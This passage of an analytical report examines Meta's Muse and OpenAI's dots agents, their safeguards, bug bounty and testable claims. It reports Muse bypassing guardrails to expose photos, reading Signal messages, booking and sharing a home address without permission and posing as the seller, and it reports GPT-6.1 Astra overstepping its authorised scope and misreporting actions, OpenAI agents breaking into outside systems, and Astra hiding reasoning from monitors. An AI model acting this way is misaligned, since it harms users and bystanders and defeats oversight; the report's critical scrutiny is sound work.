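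Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not necessarily unusual. Meta deserves credit for finding these flaws before customers arrived, and limiting what an escaped agent can reach is a sound precaution against undiscovered flaws. The episode still weakens the evidence from earlier testing. Months of staff use and red teaming had ended with a sudden rise in reported escapes, so the barrier that separates customers from one another was changing in the final days before launch. Customers who read about secure virtual machines on 8 September could not have known how recent some of the repairs were.

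### The public bug bounty

On launch day, Meta opened the Muse bug bounty to everyone. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report of an escape from the virtual machine and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Koebler found no payout higher than the larger amount on Meta's bounty site. Meta's *Payout guidelines* give the staff who assess reports sole discretion over deductions from these maximums.

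The $130,000 offer is perhaps the best sign in the launch material that Meta takes everyday harm seriously. Meta's framework covers catastrophes, but this offer is for an attack on a single customer. Anyone in the United States can open a free account and try, so researchers don't need an invitation or a contract.

A bounty is less useful for estimating how safe the product is. If nobody claims the top reward, the virtual machines may be secure, or few skilled people may have tried to break them. Meta could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many researchers took part, how many valid reports they sent and how quickly staff fixed the flaws. Security bounties also don't usually pay for ordinary mistakes, such as Muse booking the wrong date, though a researcher who gets Muse to leak an inbox might earn a large reward.

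### The launch and the promised Confidential VM

Muse launched in the United States for people aged 18 and over, Ortutay reported. They could use it through phone apps, a website or WhatsApp, and Meta said support for its AI glasses would follow. Most people pay nothing. Heavier users can buy a plan called Power for $20 a month or Maximum for $100, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

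The free tier allows 100 million tokens a week. A token is a piece of text about four characters long. An agent uses tokens quickly because it sends the record of its work back to the model at every step. A task with 50 steps of 20,000 tokens each would use a million tokens, so a user could run 100 such tasks a week. That is enough for most households, so the free tier gives a very large number of people an agent that can do real work.

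Meta widened access to Muse in steps, from employees to selected security researchers and then to the public. The last step was by far the largest, since it opened Muse to every American adult with a phone. In its launch announcement, Meta set no condition that Muse had to meet before reaching more people or countries, such as a maximum rate of wrong payments, so it is hard to call the launch a staged release in the full sense. Three weeks later, Meta connected Muse to tools for small businesses.

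Meta also announced a more private version, Muse Confidential VM, for "later this year". Currently, company policy bars Meta from looking inside a user's virtual machine, but SiliconANGLE reported that Singleton has acknowledged it would be technically possible. Meta says that in the new version, only the user will hold the key that decrypts the machine's contents, including conversations with Muse. The virtual machine will run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to prevent even the computer's operator from reading its contents. Meta does not appear to have released this version by early December 2026.

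Meta developed Confidential VM with Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal. It plans to give selected security firms access to the source code for regular audits. It also plans to publish the finished program files and a public log, so that users can check that they are connecting to the software Meta says it is running. This would give them some assurance that the audited code is the code handling their mail. At present, customers have to trust Meta's policy.

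Greater privacy may make some failures harder to find. If Meta couldn't read the contents of the machine, it couldn't look for misplaced passport numbers from the outside. It could run checks inside the machine and send the user the results, or ask users to share their records. Either would be better than relying on complaints, but Meta would probably learn less than it can now.

### Which claims an outsider can test

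A safety claim is checkable if it is precise enough, and comes with enough evidence or access, for an outsider to tell whether it is true. Meta's statements about Muse vary a good deal in how checkable they are.

| Meta's claim | Can an outsider test it? | How, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something | Yes | Give it many such tasks, some on pages with planted instructions |
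| The shop does not receive the real card number | Yes | Buy from a shop that the tester runs and read the payment record |
| The audit trail is complete | In part | Send Muse to a website that the tester controls and compare the site's log with the trail |
| Muse never sees passwords | In part | Store a made-up password and try to extract it; proof would require the code |
| One user's agent cannot reach another's | Only with access | Researchers can look for an escape, but a thorough review would need Meta's code and host computers |
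| Conversations do not reach Meta's advertising systems | Only with access | An auditor would have to trace data inside Meta |
| Meta does not train on the data of users who opt out | Only with access | An auditor would need the training records |
| No other agent provides such protections | Too vague | Meta lists the protections but does not name the rival agents it compared |
| Mistakes will be "much less frequent" and do "much less damage" | Too vague | The promise needs a definition of a mistake and a figure to compare with |

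Even the claims marked "yes" are easier to disprove than to confirm. A single purchase without a request for approval would show that the safeguard can fail. But if a tester made 1,000 purchases and Muse asked for approval every time, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 3 in 1,000. A rate that high would still produce 1,000 successes in a row about 5% of the time. If ten million people each made one purchase a day, it would also mean about 30,000 unapproved purchases daily.

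The tester would need about 300,000 purchases without a fault to show in this way that failures were rarer than one in 100,000. That would take more than 57 years on one free account at a hundred tasks a week. Ten million users making one purchase a day would reach the same number in less than an hour. Meta will therefore be able to measure rare failures long before anyone else, if it can recognise them, and outsiders will depend on what it chooses to publish.

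The expectation about mistakes matters most to customers. Sheasha attributes the improvement to "the safety systems we've built in", so he may be comparing Muse with the same agent without those systems. That test would be fairly easy to pass, since almost any approval step will stop some errors. He may instead mean that Muse will do better than rivals such as OpenClaw, or better than the version employees used early in the year, and each of these three comparisons would need different data.

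The frequency of mistakes and the damage they cause also need separate measurements. An agent that made half as many mistakes could still do more harm if it handled larger payments or if more people used it. The launch announcement contains no error rate, no number of test tasks and no result that Muse had to achieve before release. Sheasha does at least say that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", which is more useful to a customer than the word "secure". But a customer deciding whether to connect a bank card would also want to know how often it makes them.

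## What employees and outside critics reported about Muse

Meta employees were among the first to report faults in Muse, and Katie Paul of Reuters wrote two articles based on their internal posts. On launch day, 8 September 2026, Paul reported that staff had seen mixed results as recently as that week. Ten weeks later, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) drew on more than two dozen posts written since the launch. Many came from a group where employees flag problems to the team building the agent. Customers and researchers found other faults in the weeks between the two articles.

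The table sorts the main incidents by kind. In a reliability fault, the agent does a task badly or makes something up. An action beyond the request is one the user neither asked for nor permitted. A failure of data separation exposes one person's data to someone else.

| What the user had asked for | What Muse reportedly did | Kind of fault | Known fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify toys in photos of a child's party | Got around guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos | Action beyond the request, possibly data separation | None known |
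| Watch for tickets that sell out quickly | Stopped checking | Reliability | None known |
| Nothing related | Reminded the user to answer a Signal message | Action beyond the request | Apple restricted a similar route on Macs |
| Fishing weather and tides | Announced two bank balances | Reliability if invented, data separation if real | Meta says it has addressed many such messages |
| Unclear | Booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay | Action beyond the request | None known |
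| Sell a keyboard | Gave a buyer the seller's home address | Action beyond the request | None known; Meta investigated |
| Share a conversation by link | Left the conversation where strangers could find it | Data separation | Meta suspended sharing |

### Faults in launch week

The most serious post in the September article concerned the party photos. The Sentinel, the separate agent that checks Muse's dealings with the outside world, should have caught this fault, because fetching photos from iCloud means contacting Apple's servers. Paul's brief description fits two explanations. Muse may have evaded the Sentinel, which would contradict Meta's claim that Muse can't override it. Or the Sentinel may have allowed the request because the user had already connected iCloud, in which case the permission was broader than the user realised. Paul also doesn't say whether the photos belonged to the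 user or to someone else.

The employee who wanted tickets reported "many failure modes". Muse gave up checking the page after roughly a quarter of an hour. It also passed over other errors without telling the user, and sometimes switched its monitoring off for no apparent reason. Meta built its main safeguards to stop harmful actions, so a task that ends without notice would not trigger them. The audit trail might show the gap, but a user who has delegated the monitoring has little reason to check it before the tickets sell out.

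Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, posted that Muse kept logging him out, sometimes several times within a few minutes. Another employee was delighted with Muse and called it "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Meta did not respond to Paul's questions about the specific incidents.

### How Muse read Signal messages

According to the November article, an employee using Muse on her personal phone received an unexpected reminder to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that competes with Meta's WhatsApp. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that on Android, Muse had permission by default to read push notifications, the alerts that apps display on a phone.

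Signal's encryption protects a message in transit between phones. The recipient's phone then decrypts it, and a notification may display the readable text. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that the Reuters tests therefore do not show that Muse broke the encryption.

Paul enlisted people from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to try to reproduce the access. On an Android phone, Muse retrieved the messages through its notification permission. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests. The tests confirm that Muse could reach the text, but the testers had told it to read the messages. The tests therefore don't explain why Muse brought up the sister's message to the employee, who had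 asked for nothing.

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the examples in the article "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports Meta's further explanation that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

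The employee and Meta could both be right. She may have accepted notification access during setup without realising it covered private messages in an app she had never connected. Her colleague's statement about the default setting is harder to reconcile with an opt-in, though Meta says employees have different versions of Muse from the public.

Meta promises users control over which apps they connect, and Muse has a tool called Connector for this, but neither route in the tests used it. The Sentinel would not have helped if it treated the phone's permission as the user's authorisation. The weakness was probably that Meta took that authorisation to cover too much. Waldvogel (2026) quotes Paul's article as concluding that Meta was interpreting permissions "broadly". Meta could narrow these permissions by having Muse ask again the first time it reads text from an app the user has not connected.

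Meta had some warning about Muse's behavior on the Mac, because in September a columnist at *Inc.* magazine accused it of reading private chats in the Messages app. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) described Muse as uploading messages to its cloud even if the user had told it not to. In the week of Paul's November article, Apple changed the Mac's operating system to restrict the accessibility route and add permissions for agents. Two days after the article, Signal began blocking screenshots that feed Apple's and Google's own AI systems, according to Starks's *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’* (2026). Neither change affects Muse's access to notifications on Android, but users can withdraw that permission themselves.

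### Bank balances and other people's conversations

The employee who discussed fishing with Muse had never mentioned banking to it. In November, Muse told him in one of its regular messages that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He feared that he was seeing someone else's accounts. Muse also sent other employees messages about childcare, career advice and product orders, none of which they had requested. After receiving a message about collecting a coffee table, one employee suspected a "cross-account context leak", meaning that text from one user's conversation had reached another user's agent.

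In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team offered the less alarming explanation that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that the agent appeared to be hallucinating (making things up) in response. He wrote that the hallucinations tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security, and that other people had received imaginary Bitcoin balances. Roberts also said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them.

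This explanation is plausible. A language model told to say something useful, but given no news to report, may invent the kind of update a personal assistant would give. Exact figures such as $2,722.58 are not evidence of a leak, because a model can invent them as easily as round numbers. According to another passage Waldvogel quotes, many of the messages read as replies to questions the users had never asked. Muse could have delivered answers meant for other users, or the model could have invented the questions too.

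Ma reports that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but does not say who confirmed this. Paul could not establish whether the information was real, and Roberts's explanation covers only "many" of the messages. With an employee's consent, Meta could settle a case by checking the text the model received before writing the message. If the balances were in that text, they had a source; otherwise, the model very probably invented them.

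The separate virtual machines should prevent leaks between customers, but their data could still be mixed up where the language model processes it outside those machines. If Muse invented the balances, none of the main safeguards was well suited to catching the error, because a false balance is neither an attack nor an action. It is still harmful if the user relies on it to decide whether a payment will clear.

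A leak from Muse's sharing feature is better documented. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in October researchers reached 6,800 shared conversations, some containing internal company documents. Each conversation had a web address made up of a descriptive title and a random identifier. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* explains that both could appear in searchable records of the internet's naming system, so strangers could find a link that the user had meant for a few people. Isolating the virtual machines from one another did not prevent this, because users had chosen to share the conversations outside them. Meta suspended the feature.

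### A booking and a sale without permission

According to *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026), another employee in the November article reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. The approval step should prevent this, since Meta says Muse asks before making a purchase. The Sentinel may have failed, or the employee may have forgotten giving a broad permission earlier or been using a test version with different rules. Meta's only known reply is its general one about isolated incidents. If the public version made the booking without any authorisation, the case would disprove one of Meta's most checkable claims.

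Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, used Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, describes how Muse agreed a price with a buyer called Usman and sent him Robb's address. Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb was not at home and knew nothing about the sale. The family left after 20 minutes.

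Robb said he had entered the address as a pickup location but had never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. He also said Muse accepted low offers without consulting him. Meta investigated. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) says it is unclear whether Muse exceeded its permissions or acted on an authorisation it already had. A reasonable person could take "pickup location" to mean that a buyer would eventually get the address. But approving the message before Muse sent it would have taken Robb a few seconds, and he would have known that someone was coming.

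Muse later wrote, "I never asked for consent." This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can generate a convincing confession without any record of what happened. The audit trail and the Sentinel's records would be more reliable evidence of whether Muse had requested approval.

### Specialists who say the agents were rushed

Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that leading technology firms had rushed agents to market without sufficient security. He said he would love the help but does not trust Muse, dots or any other commercial agent with his email, bank details or health records. He worries that attackers could exploit an agent, or that it could "go beyond the scope" of its instructions.

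Kovetz was judging a whole class of products, so his opinion is not separate evidence of a particular flaw in Muse. But the marketplace sale fits his second worry, and the urgent repairs to the virtual machines before launch suggest that the schedule was tight. On the other side, Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Paul that Meta had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work had enabled it to "hit the minimum bar" for giving it to the public. A delay of several months shows that security affected the schedule, but outsiders can't judge the bar without knowing what Meta measured.

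Some companies have responded by keeping agents out. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let agents access customer accounts and act for customers. Amazon does not allow Muse to shop on its site. A shop may also have motives besides security, such as wanting customers to visit its pages themselves.

Mark Zuckerberg has cited Muse's protections in dismissing calls for industry-wide safety standards. He argues that companies already have reason to build safe products because they want to earn consumers' trust and avoid legal risk. But Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does. If courts enforce those terms, Meta bears less of the cost of an unwanted booking, which weakens the legal part of Zuckerberg's argument.

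### People who never signed up

The sister whose message appeared in Muse's reminder had sent it on Signal, an app that Meta doesn't own. Meta's agent could read it because of permissions on someone else's phone. She received no request for approval and has no audit trail to inspect.

Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that 3.9 billion Meta users could add information about their friends, family and contacts to Muse's memory, and that non-users cannot opt out. That figure is an upper limit, since people had downloaded Muse just over 10 million times by mid-November. But a single mailbox can contain messages from hundreds of people, so the number of people affected could be many times the number of users.

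Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* notes that Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse by default. Users can opt out, but the people who write to them can't opt out on their behalf. If a user who hasn't opted out asks Muse to summarise a friend's email about an illness, the friend's words could become training material.

Anyone who sends a message already risks the recipient forwarding it, and email services have long processed mail from people who are not their customers. An agent adds to that risk because it can remember what it reads, combine it with other messages and act on the result. An opt-out list for non-users would be awkward because Meta would need to identify them to respect their wishes. Meta could more simply exclude other people's messages from training, whatever the user's setting, and delete details about those people once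 a task is finished.

Non-users also may not know who is writing to them. Usman thought throughout that he was talking to Robb. If Muse had identified itself as an agent, he could have asked a person for confirmation before he set off. Users can also be unaware that a person is handling their task. *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Meta tested sending some tasks to a "human concierge" who made phone calls. A user who thought only software was handling a medical appointment might not have wanted a contractor to hear the details.

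### Whether the staff reports reflect well on Meta

On a favourable reading, the posts show that Meta's testing works. Employees used Muse in their own lives and noticed problems that a security team might never have looked for, such as an unwanted remark about a bank account. They reported these problems to the people building the product, one of whom offered a likely cause. Meta told Ma that it runs employee testing to get this kind of feedback so that it can add privacy safeguards. A company that encourages such reports will also end up with more embarrassing posts than one that discourages them.

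The less favourable reading is that Meta launched Muse without waiting for the fixes. Staff were still reporting serious security flaws in the week it came out. By the time of the November posts, any fault in a version shared with the public could already be affecting customers. Across Meta, major technical and security incidents had risen 40% in a year, and staff were spending 70% more time dealing with them, partly because of AI-written code and agents. These figures suggest that Meta was adding a demanding product while its engineers were already busy with repairs, though they don't measure Muse's safety.

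Meta might have fixed the iCloud fault within hours of the post, or the fault might have existed only in a staff version. The invented messages could also have come from a feature that Meta added after launch. There is stronger evidence that the problem with device permissions persisted, because the *Inc.* columnist complained in September and Paul's testers could still use the Mac route for Signal in tests published seven weeks later. Meta may have regarded this access as a feature that users had agreed to, not a fault to fix.

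The testing seems to have been good at finding faults, but apart from the delay in April there is little evidence that Meta based its release decisions on the results. Meta could strengthen the case that it did by publishing when employees reported each serious fault, when engineers fixed it and whether the public version had it in the meantime.

### How common the faults are

Whether more than two dozen posts is a lot depends on how much employees used Muse. Suppose 1,000 employees each gave it one task a day during the ten weeks between Paul's articles. Over those 70,000 tasks, 24 faults would be a rate of about one in 2,900. If 10,000 employees each gave it ten tasks a day, there would be seven million tasks, and 24 faults would be a rate of about one in 290,000. Reuters could have written the same article in either case, even though the agent would be a hundred times as reliable in the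 second.

The number of faults is also uncertain. Paul reviewed posts describing undesired actions, many from a group that exists to collect complaints, so they do not represent ordinary use. Some employees probably ignored a strange message or never noticed that a task had failed. Someone whose bank balance had appeared on a colleague's phone would have had no way of knowing. But several posts may have described a single bug that Meta fixed in a day.

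Customer stories are also likely to overrepresent failures, because people rarely write articles about bookings that go smoothly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, for example, describes a hotel booking that nearly went wrong for a reporter. Meta has disclosed that about a quarter of the people with Muse accounts return each day, which suggests that many find it useful, though users can be satisfied with an agent that is leaking data without their knowledge.

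The number of cases matters less for the Signal access, because the testers reproduced it using permissions that Muse had obtained during setup. Anyone with the same permissions and a similar device could be exposed, even if Muse has never mentioned a private message to them. Nobody outside Meta is known to have reproduced the Airbnb booking or the bank balances, so the rate for those could be anything from a few cases in total to thousands a day.

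## OpenAI released dots a day after holding back a stronger model

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Meta launched Muse. The day before, it had confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that had done badly in safety tests. Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI had released that model at the start of the month, after rating it a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI looked careful because it gave up a release just before a major conference, but the tests that led to that decision did not cover dots.

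| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and slowed its release |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra and its system card |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Launched dots, running on GPT-6 Astra |
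| 17 November | Published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 2 December | Opened dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan |

### Astra's Critical rating

When OpenAI first warned about Astra in August, it also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

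By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file.

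The company then had to guard against both criminals using Astra and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. OpenAI agents had recently acted without authorisation during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

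To hinder criminals, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests more reliably. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Because some requests still got through, the company also relies on classifiers and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. It planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first.

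The tests for unauthorised actions are more relevant to a personal agent. In one, staff gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the bait in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. In another, each trial began just after an automatic reviewer had rejected one of the model's actions in an office task. The model could stop, look for a safer method, retry a similar command or exploit a badly configured setting to avoid the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

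OpenAI also added a monitor that checks Astra's written reasoning and its actions, and pauses a task if something looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could also stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A mistaken pause could leave an overnight task unfinished in the morning.

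The monitor works less well if the model's written reasoning is misleading. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reported that OpenAI had found that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Astra was also unusually good at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so Astra's perfect record with the bait and the reviewer is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI said it takes the trend in monitoring seriously and that researchers need ways to check a model beyond reading its reasoning.

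Astra came out two days after the rating. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed this later that day. The company's prompt explanation was useful, but it's unclear whether OpenAI would have announced the cancellation if the newspaper had not found out.

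Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that one tested whether the model stayed within the scope the user had authorised and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Ray adds that the model tended not to check back for further directions.

Jain also said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against the risk of unauthorised actions. Users want some persistence, as did the Meta employee whose Muse stopped watching for tickets after 15 minutes. But if a very persistent agent booking the wedding trip found every hotel within the $900 budget full, it might cancel another of the user's reservations to free up money, or use a work account to get a corporate rate. If it then reported only the hotel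 booking, the user wouldn't know there was anything to undo.

GPT-6.1 Astra would have been an obvious choice for an always-on agent. It was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. That improvement may also have made it more likely to take actions it shouldn't.

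These faults resemble the everyday agent errors that OpenAI's framework largely leaves out, but in a model this capable they could also lead to a disaster. An agent that oversteps while looking for a hotel might cancel a reservation, while a model that can break into well-defended systems might break into one if that seemed the quickest way to finish its task. OpenAI says models with such abilities must meet a very high standard on unauthorised actions. Its decision to cancel this model's release therefore doesn't show that it would hold back a less capable model for misspending users' money.

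Ray quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a narrow failure. An outsider would need the model's scores and the required scores to judge how narrow it was. Jain's comparison with GPT-6 Astra also doesn't show how good GPT-6 Astra was. If that model exceeded its instructions in one task out of 100, a successor that did so in two would be clearly worse, but many people would hesitate to give either one a bank card.

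### Who made the decision

As far as is known, OpenAI made the decision alone. Under its framework, the chief executive or a delegate has the final say. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that a private company made it.

Jackson mainly argues that incentives favour release, because having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps acting responsibly, a competitor may take advantage of the gap. Jackson also doubts OpenAI in particular, because its agents had attacked outside organisations several times that year. After they accessed Australian government medical data, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide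 whether they are safe enough to release.

Some people suspect that companies advertise their models' dangers to make the models sound impressive. Jackson accepts that such talk has helped the industry but doubts that this was the motive here, since investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns about models. It would also be strange to advertise a product that nobody could buy.

### Later versions of Astra

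OpenAI dropped the release, but Jackson reports that it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while working on the faults. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, and developers shape much of its behavior afterwards. So it is reasonable to expect that more training could correct the faults, although outsiders have to trust OpenAI to confirm that it did.

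The next Astra arrived seven weeks later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new model for the hardest projects, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found the model extremely intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted. He wrote that it commonly showed "mission creep", taking on more than its task, and thought it might be aiming for whatever an AI grader would reward. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

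Mowshowitz's complaint sounds like one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. But he was reporting his own impression and users' mostly negative reactions, and GPT-6.2 Astra may still have done much better than the cancelled model in OpenAI's tests. The clearest evidence would be the scores of all three Astra models on the two evaluations Jain mentioned. Those scores would also matter to people with dots if OpenAI moved the agents to a newer model, since an agent they had learned to trust could start behaving differently.

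### How OpenAI limits what dots can do

Altman told the launch audience that people could delegate work to a dot as they would to a chief of staff, CBS News reported. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the safeguards that are supposed to make this reasonable, including a protected workspace, secure sign-ins, rules set by the user and a separate check before the agent acts. The overall design is similar to Muse's.

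Each dot has its own computer and browser in OpenAI's cloud, so it can work without touching the user's machine. The user can inspect the cloud computer to see what the dot is doing. TechSpot notes that people can also give a dot access to their own laptop, which removes some of the benefit of the separate workspace. A laptop may hold tax returns, family photos and an employer's files, and few people remember everything on theirs when they grant access.

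The sign-in safeguards became more important on 2 December, when OpenAI let dots use saved logins to sign in to websites. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the dot asks for permission, and the user checks the site's address and approves the login. OpenAI says the language model never sees the password when the login comes from the password manager 1Password. But the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. An attacker who misled the dot during that time would not need the password, because the dot would already be signed in as the user.

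Custom Rules let people set their own preferences for what a dot may do. A freelance designer might let a dot rearrange meetings but require approval for any message to a client. Such rules can fit a person's life better than a company's general list of sensitive actions. But they work best for dangers the user has thought of. Matt Robb would probably have forbidden Muse to give buyers his home address if it had occurred to him that Muse might do so.

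Dots also look for useful things to do without being asked. OpenAI limits this background research to read-only tools, which can't send messages, change anything in connected apps or control a browser. Before a dot acts on what it finds, the action must pass a separate check. The user must approve any purchase, and only the user can change passwords.

One early tester's dot found an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it after he approved it. Under OpenAI's rules, the dot could have found the unsent invoice during background research but could not have emailed the client at that stage. The separate check and the tester's approval then gave two chances to stop a mistake, such as billing a client who had already paid.

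This is a sensible precaution, and it addresses part of what went wrong with Muse's unrequested messages. A dot doing background research should not be able to book a holiday unprompted, but it could still tell its user about an imaginary bank balance. It might also read a planted instruction during its research, save it in its notes and follow it later when it has more powerful tools. If it searches the web, the search terms could reveal private details to another company.

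The separate check therefore has to catch many harmful actions. OpenAI's earlier test with the automatic reviewer is encouraging, because an agent that respects a refusal is much easier to control than one that looks for a way around it. But the test began after the reviewer had refused, so it did not measure how often a reviewer approves actions it should have stopped. If the check in dots missed one harmful action in ten, a perfectly obedient agent would still carry out that action. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections reduce the risk of prompt injection but do not remove it.

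### Whether a high price selects suitable users

OpenAI first offered dots to Pro and Business Premium subscribers and included one agent at no extra charge. Enterprise, education and healthcare customers could try a test version if their administrator turned it on. A Bloomberg report linked from Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026) also mentions a new $500 tier. Meta had offered Muse free to every adult in the United States on the first day.

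A high price does have some safety benefits. It limits the number of early users, so a serious flaw affects fewer people before engineers fix it. People who pay for an expensive subscription may also use AI for a living and notice strange results sooner. Someone with money to spare can also absorb a mistaken $900 payment more easily.

But people with expensive subscriptions may also have more to lose. A lawyer's or accountant's mailbox is full of confidential information about clients, who had no say in the choice of plan. People who pay more don't necessarily know how to recognise a prompt injection, and a busy executive may be less likely than a student to read each approval request. The reason for the order of release could also be commercial. An agent that works around the clock uses a lot of computing power, so a company would want to start with the customers who pay most even if the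 product were safe.

The rule for large organisations allows more careful selection of users. An administrator can decide which employees may use dots and which data they can reach, and will be accountable for that decision. OpenAI could give individuals some of the same protection by starting every new user with a low spending limit, or by requiring them to try the agent on harmless tasks before connecting a mailbox.

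Even a modest group of users can provide plenty of evidence. If 100,000 subscribers had each given a dot ten tasks a day, the dots would have completed 64 million tasks in the 64 days between the launch and the opening to Plus subscribers. A fault that affected one task in 100,000 would have occurred about 640 times. Starting small was therefore useful if OpenAI looked closely at what the first dots did, including when nobody complained.

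OpenAI was less cautious about the timing of the next step. On 2 December, it opened dots to Plus subscribers and introduced sign-ins with saved logins, so a larger group of people received a more powerful agent at once. If OpenAI had given the new feature to Pro subscribers for a few weeks first, it could have found problems while fewer accounts were exposed. OpenAI is not known to have published any result that dots had to achieve before the expansion.

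### What OpenAI published about dots

OpenAI had released an earlier agent, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025. It combined a research tool, a browser that could carry out tasks on websites, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. The same day, the company published the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, which included a section on reducing the risks specific to that product. OpenAI gave two reasons for new safeguards: more people would use the agent, and it had access to a terminal.

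OpenAI also applied its safeguards for High biological and chemical capability to the launch. It published the agent's rating and its reasoning in the card. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious.

Dots came with a separate account of their safety features, and the underlying model already had its own card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Much of the card is relevant to agents, including sections on prompt injection, obeying restrictions, deceiving users and unintended communication with other agents. It also includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. In its overview of Astra's safety, OpenAI says the model resists prompt injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in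 realistic browsing and office settings.

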